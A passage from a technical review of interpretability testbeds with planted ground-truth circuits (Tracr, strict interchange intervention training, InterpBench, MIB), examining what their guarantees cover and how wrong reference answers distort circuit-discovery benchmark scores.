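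Redefining variables can make quite different programs look equivalent. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four bits. One program tests whether the first two bits are equal, does the same for the last two, and then checks whether the two results agree. The other also tests the first two bits, but calculates its answer directly from all four. We can calculate either program's variables from the other's. But reversing the result for the first two bits changes the first program's output and has no effect on the second's. The programs are equivalent only if changing one variable in the first can count as changing two variables together in the second.

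The reply therefore works when one description is a less detailed version of another and both predict the same effects, but not when two explanations at the same level of description predict different effects or put the same step in different places. Méloux and colleagues kept that level fixed when they counted explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that simplicity may not be enough to choose between explanations. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the network exchanges the two simplest explanations, so they are equally simple.

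Agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions also does not establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

### What a passed test certifies

Suppose a designer assigns each step of the planted algorithm to particular neurons, runs every possible swap and gets an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. The network's output then matches the algorithm's prediction for each of those swaps. If the designer ran only a sample, the result estimates the success rate across all swaps, with some chance of error. Neither result covers components the designer never changed, or rules out another algorithm that predicts the same outputs.

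If the designer had to search for the neurons or learn a map, the result also depends on what the search allowed. A search over rotations found no carry step in Llama, but the model could still have one, stored in a form that no rotation can isolate. Reports of an IIA score should therefore state the swaps and the kinds of map that the search could use, because the score measures agreement only on those swaps and under those maps.

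## Which ways of building a testbed guarantee its ground truth?

A designer can build a network so that it has to use the planted algorithm, rather than rely on tests of the finished network. In general, the more the designer leaves to training, the more the network resembles an ordinary one and the weaker the guarantee.

### Compiling a program into weights

The compiler Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest guarantee. It produces transformer weights from programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others choose which positions to read and average their values, as an attention head does.

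Their main example needs one operation of each kind. It calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

1. An indicator is 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere.
2. The fraction is the average of the indicator over the current position and all earlier ones.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

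1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It turns each operation into an attention or MLP block. An MLP block works as a lookup table for categories, and approximates a function of a number with straight-line segments.
4. It arranges the blocks in layers so that every value is ready before a later block needs it.
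5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable.
6. It writes the blocks out as weight matrices.

For the fraction program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the indicator and one for the fraction. One MLP layer computes the indicator and one attention head averages it. The network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing, because the two types have to alternate.

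Because Tracr sets every weight, the designer knows what each one is for. The approximations in step 3 can cause small errors, and any mistake in the program ends up in the weights. Even then, the reference answer is correct if it records the program itself and not a description of the task. This is worth checking when language models write the programs, as they did for TracrBench, a large set of Tracr models, and for 26 programs that Gupta and colleagues generated with GPT-4.

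The disadvantage of compiled models is that they are unrealistic. Most of their weights are zero, and step 5 keeps their features in separate directions, whereas features in trained networks often share directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, not as full validation.

### Even a little training can change the mechanism

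Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that converts between the full stream and a smaller one. The loss penalised wrong answers and any difference between the original and compressed models' outputs at each layer.

The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled model. Their average cosine similarity stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The compiled model uses a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a quantity in a single dimension.

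After this change, a reference answer that lists heads and layers might still be correct, but one that lists directions in the stream would be wrong. Lindner and colleagues trained only one matrix and penalised departures from the plan, but they still concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth.

### Putting swaps into the loss

Interchange intervention training penalises a network when a swap gives the wrong result. For a step *V* of the algorithm and the component *C* assigned to it, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the loss as

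Σ Loss(algorithm's output after swapping *V*, network's output after swapping *C*),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a base and a source input. They proved that if this loss is zero, the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output for every swap of that component. The proof covers one step of the algorithm at a time.

Their smallest example is a network for AND, which should output "true" only if the bits *a* and *b* are both 1. It computes *h*₁ = 0.45*a* + 0.05*b* and *h*₂ = 0.05*a* + 0.5*b*, and outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1. The output is correct for all four inputs.

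In the plan, *h*₁ carries *a* and *h*₂ carries *b*. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping *h*₁ should make both bits 1 and the answer "true". But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%.

One training update on a failed swap raised the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowered the threshold to 0.95. All 32 swaps then worked. Larger networks are harder to correct, and Geiger and colleagues report rarely seeing perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in complex networks.

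### The components without a role

This loss involves only the components in the planned circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a three-node network that should output 3*x* + 2. Only one node belongs to the planned circuit. Suppose that this node computes 3*x* + 2, the two spare nodes compute *x* and −*x*, and the network adds up all three. The output is always correct because the spare nodes cancel.

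With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, the network normally gives 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping the planned node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts, so the loss is zero. But swapping the node that computes *x* gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although that node should have no effect.

Strict training adds a second loss to penalise this:

Σ Loss(correct output for the base, network's output after swapping *U*),

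where *U* is a component without a role. In the example, the loss compares 8 with 5 and pushes the network to stop using the spare node. A third term is the ordinary loss, measured without any swaps.

### How Gupta and colleagues built and checked InterpBench

InterpBench consists of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues made with strict training. The planned algorithms for 85 of them come from Tracr programs. The last one follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 small circuit that earlier researchers found for naming the other person in a sentence. The paper evaluates this last model and 16 of the others.

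The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the compiled models, so that some heads can be spare. Each head in the compiled model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained one, and each MLP layer to the MLP layer at the same depth. The researchers trained the 16 main models until they scored 100% on the validation inputs for both IIA and its strict version, which is the share of swaps of spare components that leave the output unchanged.

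They then swapped components one at a time in three kinds of model and counted how often the output changed. In the compiled models, components outside the circuit had little effect. After ordinary interchange intervention training, many components outside the circuit had large effects. After strict training, their effects were zero or close to it, and the largest was 9%, in the model for the fraction program.

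Conversely, in the model that copies its input, at least one component of the recorded circuit had no measurable effect under the kind of swap that defines the circuit. An interpretability method would still score lower for leaving that component out.

Strict training produces more realistic networks than compilation does. For the fraction program, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. A divergence of zero means the distributions are identical. The researchers also measured accuracy after removing the components that the circuit discovery method ACDC rejected at different thresholds. The accuracies of strictly trained models had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

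However, each network performs only one task. Its gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes, are also very small, possibly because it was trained until it scored 100% on both measures. This could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

### The swaps that training leaves out

At each training step, the original procedure draws a base, a source, one step of the planned algorithm and one spare component. It swaps the component assigned to the algorithm's step, and then separately swaps the spare one. It therefore never tests the effect of swapping:

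- the components for two or more steps of the algorithm together;
- two or more spare components together;
- a spare component together with one that has a role;
- a single connection, or only part of a head or layer.

*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a concern about training that swaps only one spare component at a time. Two spare heads could both help with the task, each compensating when the other is swapped. The concern was speculative, but a small example shows that this can happen in principle.

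Suppose that both spare nodes in the 3*x* + 2 network compute *x*, and that the network adds (first node − *x*)(second node − *x*) to its output. This product is normally zero, and it stays zero if only one node changes. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, swapping both adds 3 × 3 = 9. The correct output is 5 in every row of this table:

| Spare nodes swapped | Nodes compute *x* and −*x* | Nodes feed the hidden product |
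|---|---|---|
| First only | 8 | 5 |
| Second only | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 14 |

Swapping one node at a time reveals only the first fault, and swapping both together reveals only the second. To fix this, Anders and Garriga-Alonso include each spare component in a swap with a probability of 50%, so that training covers different combinations. Gupta and colleagues used this version for the 69 models they added later, but they trained their 16 main models with the weaker procedure. Some of the later models fall slightly short of 100% strict accuracy. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs reaches 99.6%.

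Anders and Garriga-Alonso also made the validation stricter. The earlier code measured IIA on only one component per batch of validation inputs, while theirs measured it on every component and averaged the results. The original 100% scores therefore came from a less thorough test than a reader might assume.

It is unclear whether hidden joint effects occur in the 16 main models. Replacing spare components with their averages one at a time had little or no effect. When all of them were replaced at once, accuracy was between 63% and 100% in the 14 models that choose between categories, and 52.5% and 0% in the two that output a number.

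The 0% figure is for the fraction program, where an answer counts as correct only if it changes by less than 0.05. The figure is 84.1% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Small shifts from several components could add up to errors of this size. Gupta and colleagues also point out that replacing many components at once can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. These explanations are plausible, but they don't rule out backup behaviour.

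### Spare components can supply constants

Strict training lets a spare component contribute to the output as long as its contribution doesn't depend on the input. For example, a spare node could always output 7 while the rest of the network subtracts 7. Replacing the node's value with its value on another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero turns a network output of 5 into −2.

This probably explains much of what Gupta and colleagues found with zero ablation. Setting single spare components to zero changed some outputs in 8 of the 16 main models. In the model that subtracts the fraction of closing tokens from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing the median spare component changed 75% of outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing a component in the recorded circuit never changed the output, while zeroing one outside it changed up to 10% of outputs.

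The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but cite the widely held view that zero ablation is unreliable. Most of the spare components with large effects had small activations that varied little, as the constant explanation predicts. The researchers don't know what the few exceptions do.

Whether a constant belongs to the circuit depends partly on how the circuit is defined. If a benchmark excludes constants, its documentation should state this, because a method that ablates components by setting their outputs to zero could have a good reason to include constants and still receive a lower score.

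### What happens inside a head or layer

An attention head uses queries and keys to set the weight of each position, and values to determine what it copies from each position. Strict training constrains only the head's output. Gupta and colleagues note that a head can therefore meet this constraint by changing where it attends, what it copies, or both. Many circuit discovery methods select queries, keys and values separately, so for scoring, they count the whole head as selected if a method selects any of the three.

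This limit matters for cases like the Clock and the Pizza, two algorithms for modular addition. In a one-layer network, all the information about the two numbers reaches the equals sign through attention. Replacing the whole attention output with the one from a source input therefore gives the source's answer, whether the heads multiplied (the Clock) or only averaged (the Pizza). A guarantee about whole layers can't distinguish the two algorithms through such swaps.

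InterpBench's language task has an even coarser guarantee, because the researchers assigned each step of its algorithm to an entire layer. The guarantee covers which layer performs each step, but not which heads within that layer.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) nevertheless built more detailed reference answers on these records in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They labelled the roles of 163 components in 84 of InterpBench's circuits by tracing each component to a variable in the original program. For the fraction program, they label the MLP layer an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". The program guarantees these labels for the compiled model. For the trained model, the swaps are evidence for what each component's output represents, but the component could calculate that output in a different way.

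The circuits are also very small, averaging 1.94 components. A program that doubles every number needs only one MLP layer, so the record shows that this layer does the doubling but not how the layer does it. These limits affect recent work too, since Geng and colleagues used InterpBench's planned computations as ground truth in October 2026.

A hand-analysed circuit offers even less certainty about the ground truth. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small itself changed 99.9% of the answers on the sentence task, but the published circuit that other researchers use as a reference doesn't include that layer.

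### Giving several tasks the same layer

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also wanted a network with neurons that respond to unrelated things, as real networks have. They designed four algorithms by hand, including two for checking brackets, and first trained each into its own transformer to confirm that this was feasible. They then used strict training to put several algorithms into one network, with separate attention heads but shared MLP layers.

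This method controls which layer each task uses, but not which neurons. The tasks could share neurons, or training could give each task its own group of neurons within the layer. The researchers hoped the tasks would share neurons but didn't force them to, because they wanted sharing to arise naturally. They ran out of time to test whether it had. Until someone tests this, these networks can serve as testbeds only for tasks that share a layer.

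### Training that stays close to known weights

A designer can also start from weights that implement an algorithm exactly and limit how far training moves them. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* tries this on texture classification. The starting algorithm, the scattering transform, compares an image with small wave patterns of different sizes and orientations, keeps the strength of each match, repeats these steps on the result, and averages over space.

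The researchers then trained the network with an added penalty, *λ*‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖², where *θ*₀ is the list of starting weights and *θ* is the current list. A larger *λ* keeps the network closer to the algorithm. On one set of textures, using all the training data, the results were:

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed scattering transform, with only the final classifier trained | 35.4% |
| Started from the transform, *λ* = 1 | 40.8% |
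| Started from the transform, *λ* = 0.1 | 42.3% |
| Started from the transform, *λ* = 0 | 43.3% |
| Same architecture, random starting weights | 34.1% |

The gain in accuracy is therefore smaller when the weights stay closer to the algorithm.

The paper proves a guarantee about how well the network generalises. If the weights stay within a distance *R* of their starting point, and small changes to them have only small effects on the output, the bound on the gap between training and test error grows in proportion to *R* and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The paper doesn't prove that the network still runs the algorithm, and the researchers claim only that it "roughly" keeps the original interpretation.

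They support this claim by examining the trained filters, the weights that initially held the wave patterns. One check is whether a filter's weights still average to zero, as a wave pattern's must, but a filter can pass without being a wave pattern. A better check compares each filter with the closest pattern in the original family. Filters that moved less from their starting weights matched this family better. Filters that started as wave patterns also matched it better than filters that started from random weights and moved equally far.

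These checks cover the individual filters and their overall arrangement, but not everything that training can change. For example, the original algorithm processes each colour channel separately, while training lets the network combine them. A benchmark could use the starting network's record as a first hypothesis about the trained network, but would still need interventions to confirm that hypothesis.

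### Learning a formula and then compiling it

It is also possible to learn from data and still get an exact record, by learning the algorithm before building the network. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, do this for tasks with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1:

1. Estimate how often flipping each input bit changes the label, and choose a small set of the most influential bits.
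2. Use a standard logic program, Espresso, to find a short formula of ANDs, ORs and negations on those bits.
3. Find the errors that remain, fit another formula to them in the same way, and combine the formulas with XOR. Repeat this up to a fixed number of times.
4. Replace every operation in the final formula with a small group of ReLU neurons.

If *s* is the number of 1s among *r* inputs, the neurons compute AND as ReLU(*s* − *r* + 1) − ReLU(*s* − *r*). This is 1 when all the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two inputs, XOR simplifies to ReLU(*s*) − 2ReLU(*s* − 1), the same calculation as network A's in the first section's XOR example.

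Ghoukasian and Kratsios proved that the network matches the learned formula on every input made up of 0s and 1s. The proof doesn't cover values in between, such as 0.5, and may not hold after further training. It also applies to groups of neurons, since a single neuron may have no meaning of its own.

The formula can be wrong about the task. With 23 input bits, 8 of which mattered, and 4,000 examples, the method averaged only 60.7% accuracy. With 15 bits, 1,000 examples and formulas on up to 8 bits at a time, it reached 99.3%, compared with 72.7% for an ordinarily trained ReLU network of similar size. The low accuracy isn't a problem for a testbed, because in both cases the formula is an exact record of what the network computes.

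However, the method has the same weakness as Tracr. Gradient descent does not set the weights, which are small whole numbers such as 1 and −2. A designer who already has an algorithm in mind can compile it directly without learning a formula first. Learning the formula is useful mainly for producing many networks with known circuits without writing each one by hand.

### The guarantees compared

The guarantees for the training methods below apply to the inputs and swaps the researchers checked. Even an exact record doesn't exclude other valid descriptions of the same weights.

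| Method | What the designer can rely on | Level of detail | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | Correct outputs on the tested inputs | None inside the network | The network uses any other algorithm that fits |
| Tracr | The network executes the program | Every weight and direction | Unrealistic weights, mistakes in the program, small approximation errors |
| Tracr followed by compression | Similar outputs, with the original blocks frozen | Blocks, but not how they encode values | The network stores a variable in a different form |
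| Interchange intervention training | Swapping a planned component has the predicted effect | The assigned components, often whole heads or layers | Spare components also affect the output |
| Strict training, one spare component at a time | As above, and no single spare component matters when swapped | Whole heads and layers | Joint effects, constants, a different method inside a component |
| Strict training, random sets of spare components | As above, and combinations of spare components rarely matter | Whole heads and layers | Constants, untested combinations with planned components, a different method inside a component |
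| Strict training with several tasks | Which heads and MLP layers each task uses | Whole heads and layers | The tasks may not share any neurons |
| Training near known weights | An exact algorithm before training, and a limited change afterwards | Individual filters, approximately | The algorithm changes although the weights stay close |
| Learning a Boolean formula, then compiling it | An exact match with the formula on inputs of 0 and 1 | Small groups of neurons | Unrealistic weights, a formula that is wrong for the task, loss of the certificate after further training |

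## How does a wrong reference answer distort benchmark scores?

A benchmark for circuit discovery compares the connections a method selects with those in a reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, a method can lose marks for describing the network correctly. Whether this also changes the ranking of methods depends on where the errors are.

### A constructed example

Suppose a network has 20 connections and the reference answer marks 6 of them. The network also uses 6 connections, but only 3 of those are marked. That gives four groups:

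- 3 connections that are used and marked
- 3 that are used but not marked
- 3 that are marked but not used
- 11 that are neither used nor marked

A perfect method selects exactly the 6 connections the network uses. Half of its selections are marked in the reference answer, so its precision is 50%. It finds half of the marked connections, so its recall is also 50%.

AUROC is the chance that a random marked connection gets a higher score than a random unmarked one, with ties counting half. There are 6 × 14 = 84 such pairs. The marked connection scores higher in 33 of them and lower in 9, and the other 42 are ties. The perfect method's AUROC is therefore (33 + 21)/84 = 0.643. A method that ignored the network and returned the expected algorithm would score 1.

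Other errors in the reference answer cost a perfect method more or less than this:

| What the network really uses | Precision | Recall | AUROC of a perfect method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 marked connections | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| The 6 marked connections and 3 more | 67% | 100% | 0.893 |
| Only 3 of the marked connections | 100% | 50% | 0.750 |
| 3 marked connections and 3 others | 50% | 50% | 0.643 |
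| 6 connections, none of them marked | 0% | 0% | 0.286 |

These figures assume that the method gives every selected connection the same score. Many methods rank the connections instead, and their AUROC then depends partly on chance. With 3 marked connections and 3 others in use, a perfect ranking puts all the used connections above all the unused ones, but its AUROC can range from 0.393 to 0.893, depending on the order within each group.

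Benchmarks usually average over many networks, which hides the problem. Suppose 4 of 16 networks use 3 marked connections and 3 unmarked ones, and the other 12 have correct reference answers. A perfect method that only selects or rejects connections then averages (12 + 4 × 0.643)/16 = 0.911, so it looks like a good method that makes some mistakes. A method that always returned the expected algorithm would average 1. Against the ground truth, the perfect method would average 1 and the other method 0.911.

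### When the ranking changes

For a method that only selects or rejects connections, AUROC is the average of two shares: the marked connections that it selects and the unmarked ones that it rejects. Let *f* be the share of the marked but unused connections that the method selects, and *u* the share of the used but unmarked ones. In the example with 3 connections in each of these groups, the wrong reference answer changes the method's AUROC by

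(30/84)(*f* − *u*), or about 0.357(*f* − *u*).

If two methods have the same *f* − *u*, their scores rise or fall by the same amount, so their order and the gap between them stay the same. The ranking reverses if the worse method is biased towards the marked connections strongly enough to make up for its real mistakes.

| What the method selects | AUROC against the ground truth | AUROC against the reference answer |
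|---|---|---|
| The 6 used connections | 1 | 0.643 |
| The 6 used connections and 2 that are neither used nor marked | 0.929 | 0.571 |
| The 3 shared connections, 1 other used one and 1 other marked one | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| The 6 marked connections | 0.643 | 1 |

Adding 2 irrelevant connections lowers a method's score by 0.071 under either answer, so the perfect method still outscores the one that selects too many. But under the wrong reference answer, the perfect method scores lower than a method that finds only 4 of the 6 used connections. A method can gain this advantage without any information about the expected algorithm, just by missing some of the connections that the reference answer wrongly leaves out.

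A better method usually finds more of those unmarked connections, so a wrong reference answer tends to shrink its lead even when the ranking stays the same. If only 4 of 16 networks are affected, a method's average changes by a quarter as much as if all 16 were. In this example, such an error could then account for a difference of at most 0.179 between two methods.

The ranking of APD and SPD on the compressed computation model depends on which reference answer is used. For the model's output weights, APD matched the original answer of about 100 components, while SPD matched the later answer of one large component.

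### Planted patterns in graph networks

Researchers had already run into this problem with graph neural networks. These networks take a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and update each node using information from its neighbours. Explanation methods try to find the nodes or edges that led to a prediction. To test these methods, designers often attach a small pattern to a random graph, such as five nodes in the shape of a house. They base the labels on the pattern and record it as the correct explanation. But training only requires the network to predict the labels, so it doesn't have to use the whole pattern.

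Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, criticised this way of scoring explanations. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) sets out several of the faults involved:

- The graph may contain more evidence than the network needs, so the network can rely on a part that the designer didn't record.
- The network may be a weak predictor that uses an entirely different rationale from the planted one.
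- The recorded explanation may be so easy to recover that choosing a random node or edge does well.

Redundant evidence and weak networks lower the scores of accurate methods, as in the constructed example. An explanation that is too easy to recover raises the scores of bad methods. For example, if a reference answer marked 18 of 20 connections, a random selection would have an average precision of 90%. AUROC corrects for this because random scores have an average AUROC of 0.5 however many connections are marked.

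The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, by Faber and colleagues, covers three tasks (infection, community and saturation) and repeats each experiment ten times by default. Faber and colleagues tested five explanation methods on networks with accuracies between 81% and 100%, according to *GraphFramEx* (2022), a later framework for comparing such methods. A network with 81% accuracy gets about one prediction in five wrong, and a pattern that determines the correct label can't fully explain the wrong predictions.

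*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also finds pitfalls in how researchers generate synthetic data and in the measures they use to score explanations, and these problems can combine. For example, if part of the house were enough to predict the labels and a network used only that part, a perfect explanation method would have full precision but lose recall for leaving out the rest.

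A planted pattern can still be close enough to the truth to rank methods correctly. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored methods in two ways on three datasets with recorded explanations. One score measured agreement with the recorded explanation, and the other measured whether the network's prediction changed when the selected part of the graph was removed and stayed the same when only that part was kept. The two scores ranked the methods similarly, and the researchers concluded that the second can stand in for the first when there is no recorded explanation. This is reassuring for those three datasets, but the two scores can't be assumed to agree on a dataset where nobody has compared them.

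### How a guaranteed answer can still favour some methods

Even when the reference answer is correct, the network and the scoring rules can distort scores by favoring some methods over others. InterpBench, whose designers trained its networks to follow known circuits, shows both effects.

Gupta and colleagues used its 16 main models to compare ACDC with four other methods:

- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many.
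- Edgewise subnetwork probing does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of swapping each connection from gradients, without making the swaps.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between the original and swapped values.

Each method's AUROC was calculated over connections. The effect size below is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for the other method.

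| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing. Earlier tests on a few tasks, including circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two. Errors in the hand-found circuits may have contributed to this. For the published GPT-2 circuit that names the other person in a sentence, swapping a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, excluding the first MLP layer. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

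Gupta and colleagues say they used a test that treats the two sets of scores as independent. With 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.541 would then give a p-value of about 0.7, not the reported 0.028. The reported values fit a paired test, which compares two methods on the same network. If the test was paired, ACDC beat edgewise probing fairly consistently but by small amounts.

Part of ACDC's lead over ordinary subnetwork probing could also come from the scoring rule. Ordinary probing selects components, so to score it on connections, the researchers counted a connection as selected if both its ends were selected. Suppose a circuit passes information from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*. In a transformer, *A* can also connect directly to *C* through the residual stream. If the circuit doesn't use that direct connection, a method that correctly selects all three components is still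 scored as wrongly including it. The edgewise version of subnetwork probing avoids this rule, and it scored significantly higher than ordinary probing and much closer to ACDC.

### Small gradients after strict training

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in their strictly trained models could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC.

A constructed example shows how this could happen. Suppose an output stays at 0 until an activation reaches 0.4, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.6, and stays there. If the activation is 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input, replacing the base activation with the source activation changes the output from 0 to 1. ACDC makes this swap and measures the full effect. EAP multiplies the change in activation by the gradient at the base input, which gives 1 × 0 = 0, so it misses the connection.

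Integrated gradients can fix this. At activations of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the gradients are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, which gives the correct effect.

The ranking is consistent with this explanation, because EAP was the weakest method and EAP with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. But EAP's estimates are also known to be poor in ordinary networks, so its low scores needn't come from strict training. Edgewise probing also relies on gradients, yet it did nearly as well as ACDC. One could test the explanation by stopping strict training at different points and checking whether EAP's score falls as the gradients shrink.

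The ranking also varied between tasks. On a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every method except EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why. They caution that results on such small models, each with a single circuit, may not carry over to larger ones.

### Scoring circuits without a ground truth

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so a benchmark for them needs a score that doesn't require them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The main tasks are naming the other person in a sentence, two-digit arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

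The benchmark measures how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit takes its values from another input. If *m* is the logit difference between the correct answers for the two inputs, the circuit's faithfulness is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit)).

It is 0 if the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 if it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues calculate it for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

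- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match.

Random circuits on GPT-2 have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. This is expected if random circuits recover almost nothing until they contain half of the connections. The two largest circuit sizes are 50% and 100%, and a straight line from 0 to 1 between them adds 0.25 to the area under the curve.

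CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the correct answer. One version of EAP reached 3.70 on Gemma-2, so its circuits favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the full model did. Such a circuit may be useful for finding what helps the model, but it doesn't accurately describe the whole mechanism. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD when that is the goal.

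Neither score uses a reference circuit, so a wrong one cannot distort either score. But both test only whether circuits reproduce the logit difference under one kind of swap, and many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR.

### Where the two kinds of score disagree

The benchmark also includes one small model with a recorded circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained it by closely following the InterpBench method, on the task of naming the other person in a sentence, and they score methods on it by AUROC. Several methods did much better on one kind of score than on the other:

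| Method | AUROC on the model with a recorded circuit | CMD on GPT-2, same task |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients, through activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP, using values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, through inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swapping each connection and measuring the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |

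Swapping each connection separately had the best CMD and the worst AUROC. Across the ten non-random methods with both scores, the rank correlation between performance on the two is about −0.08. Without the exact swaps, it is about 0.29, which is still weak. Some disagreement is expected because the scores come from two different models.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact swaps may have done poorly because they used fewer examples for this slow method, or because effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when several change together. Using too few examples probably isn't the whole explanation, because noise should push AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28.

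An error in the reference answer could also have contributed to the low score for exact swaps. Strict training never swaps a single connection, so it doesn't guarantee that each connection in the reference answer carries the planned information. In the constructed example, a perfect method scored 0.286 when the network used none of the connections in the reference answer. This model's reference answer is unlikely to be that wrong, since another method scored 0.81 against it, but we can't conclude from the low score alone that exact swaps are a bad method.

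The same results are evidence against the idea that EAP generally does worse on strictly trained models. Plain EAP scored 0.73 here, slightly above one version with integrated gradients and below the other.

### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. They uploaded either circuits of nine sizes or a score for each connection, and the organisers evaluated them on hidden test data. The results include AUROC on the model with a recorded circuit for some existing methods but for none of the entries, so the entries are compared only on CPR and CMD.

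Which entry led depended on the measure. A method that combined the scores of four others had the highest CPR on GPT-2, at 2.43. Another team's method, which removed connections whose estimated effects changed sign between samples, generally did well on CMD. But it did worse than an existing version of EAP on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.13 for EAP.

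### Scoring a variable that may not exist

The benchmark's second track does assume an algorithm. Entrants look for a particular variable inside a language model, using a reversible map from activations to new coordinates. For most tasks, the score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) that the assumed algorithm achieves with that map.

When the task is adding numbers, for example, the assumed algorithm stores whether to carry a 1. Mueller and colleagues found little sign of this variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the model's activations, reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 66% in the best layer of Llama 3.1. All the methods were at chance on Gemma-2. For the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, DAS reached 93% and 96% on the same two models.

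Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate. If there is none, the low scores are correct, and a method that scored higher would be finding a false match. As in the constructed example, the benchmark would then score a method higher for returning the expected algorithm than for describing the network.

They also write that beating their results on this task will require genuine progress, but entrants who can use flexible maps might beat them without it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation and found what was probably a false match for the carry in the same Llama model. In the shared task, one team made large gains on the second track with methods that included nonlinear maps. The hidden test data guard against maps that only memorise their training examples.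 To show that the gains come from the model and not the map, one would also need to try the same maps on an untrained network.

*MIB* defines the carry as 1 when the last digits add up to more than 10, but a sum of exactly 10 also requires a carry. If the benchmark's code follows that definition, its reference answer is wrong for 9 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits.

### When planting makes the answer too easy to find

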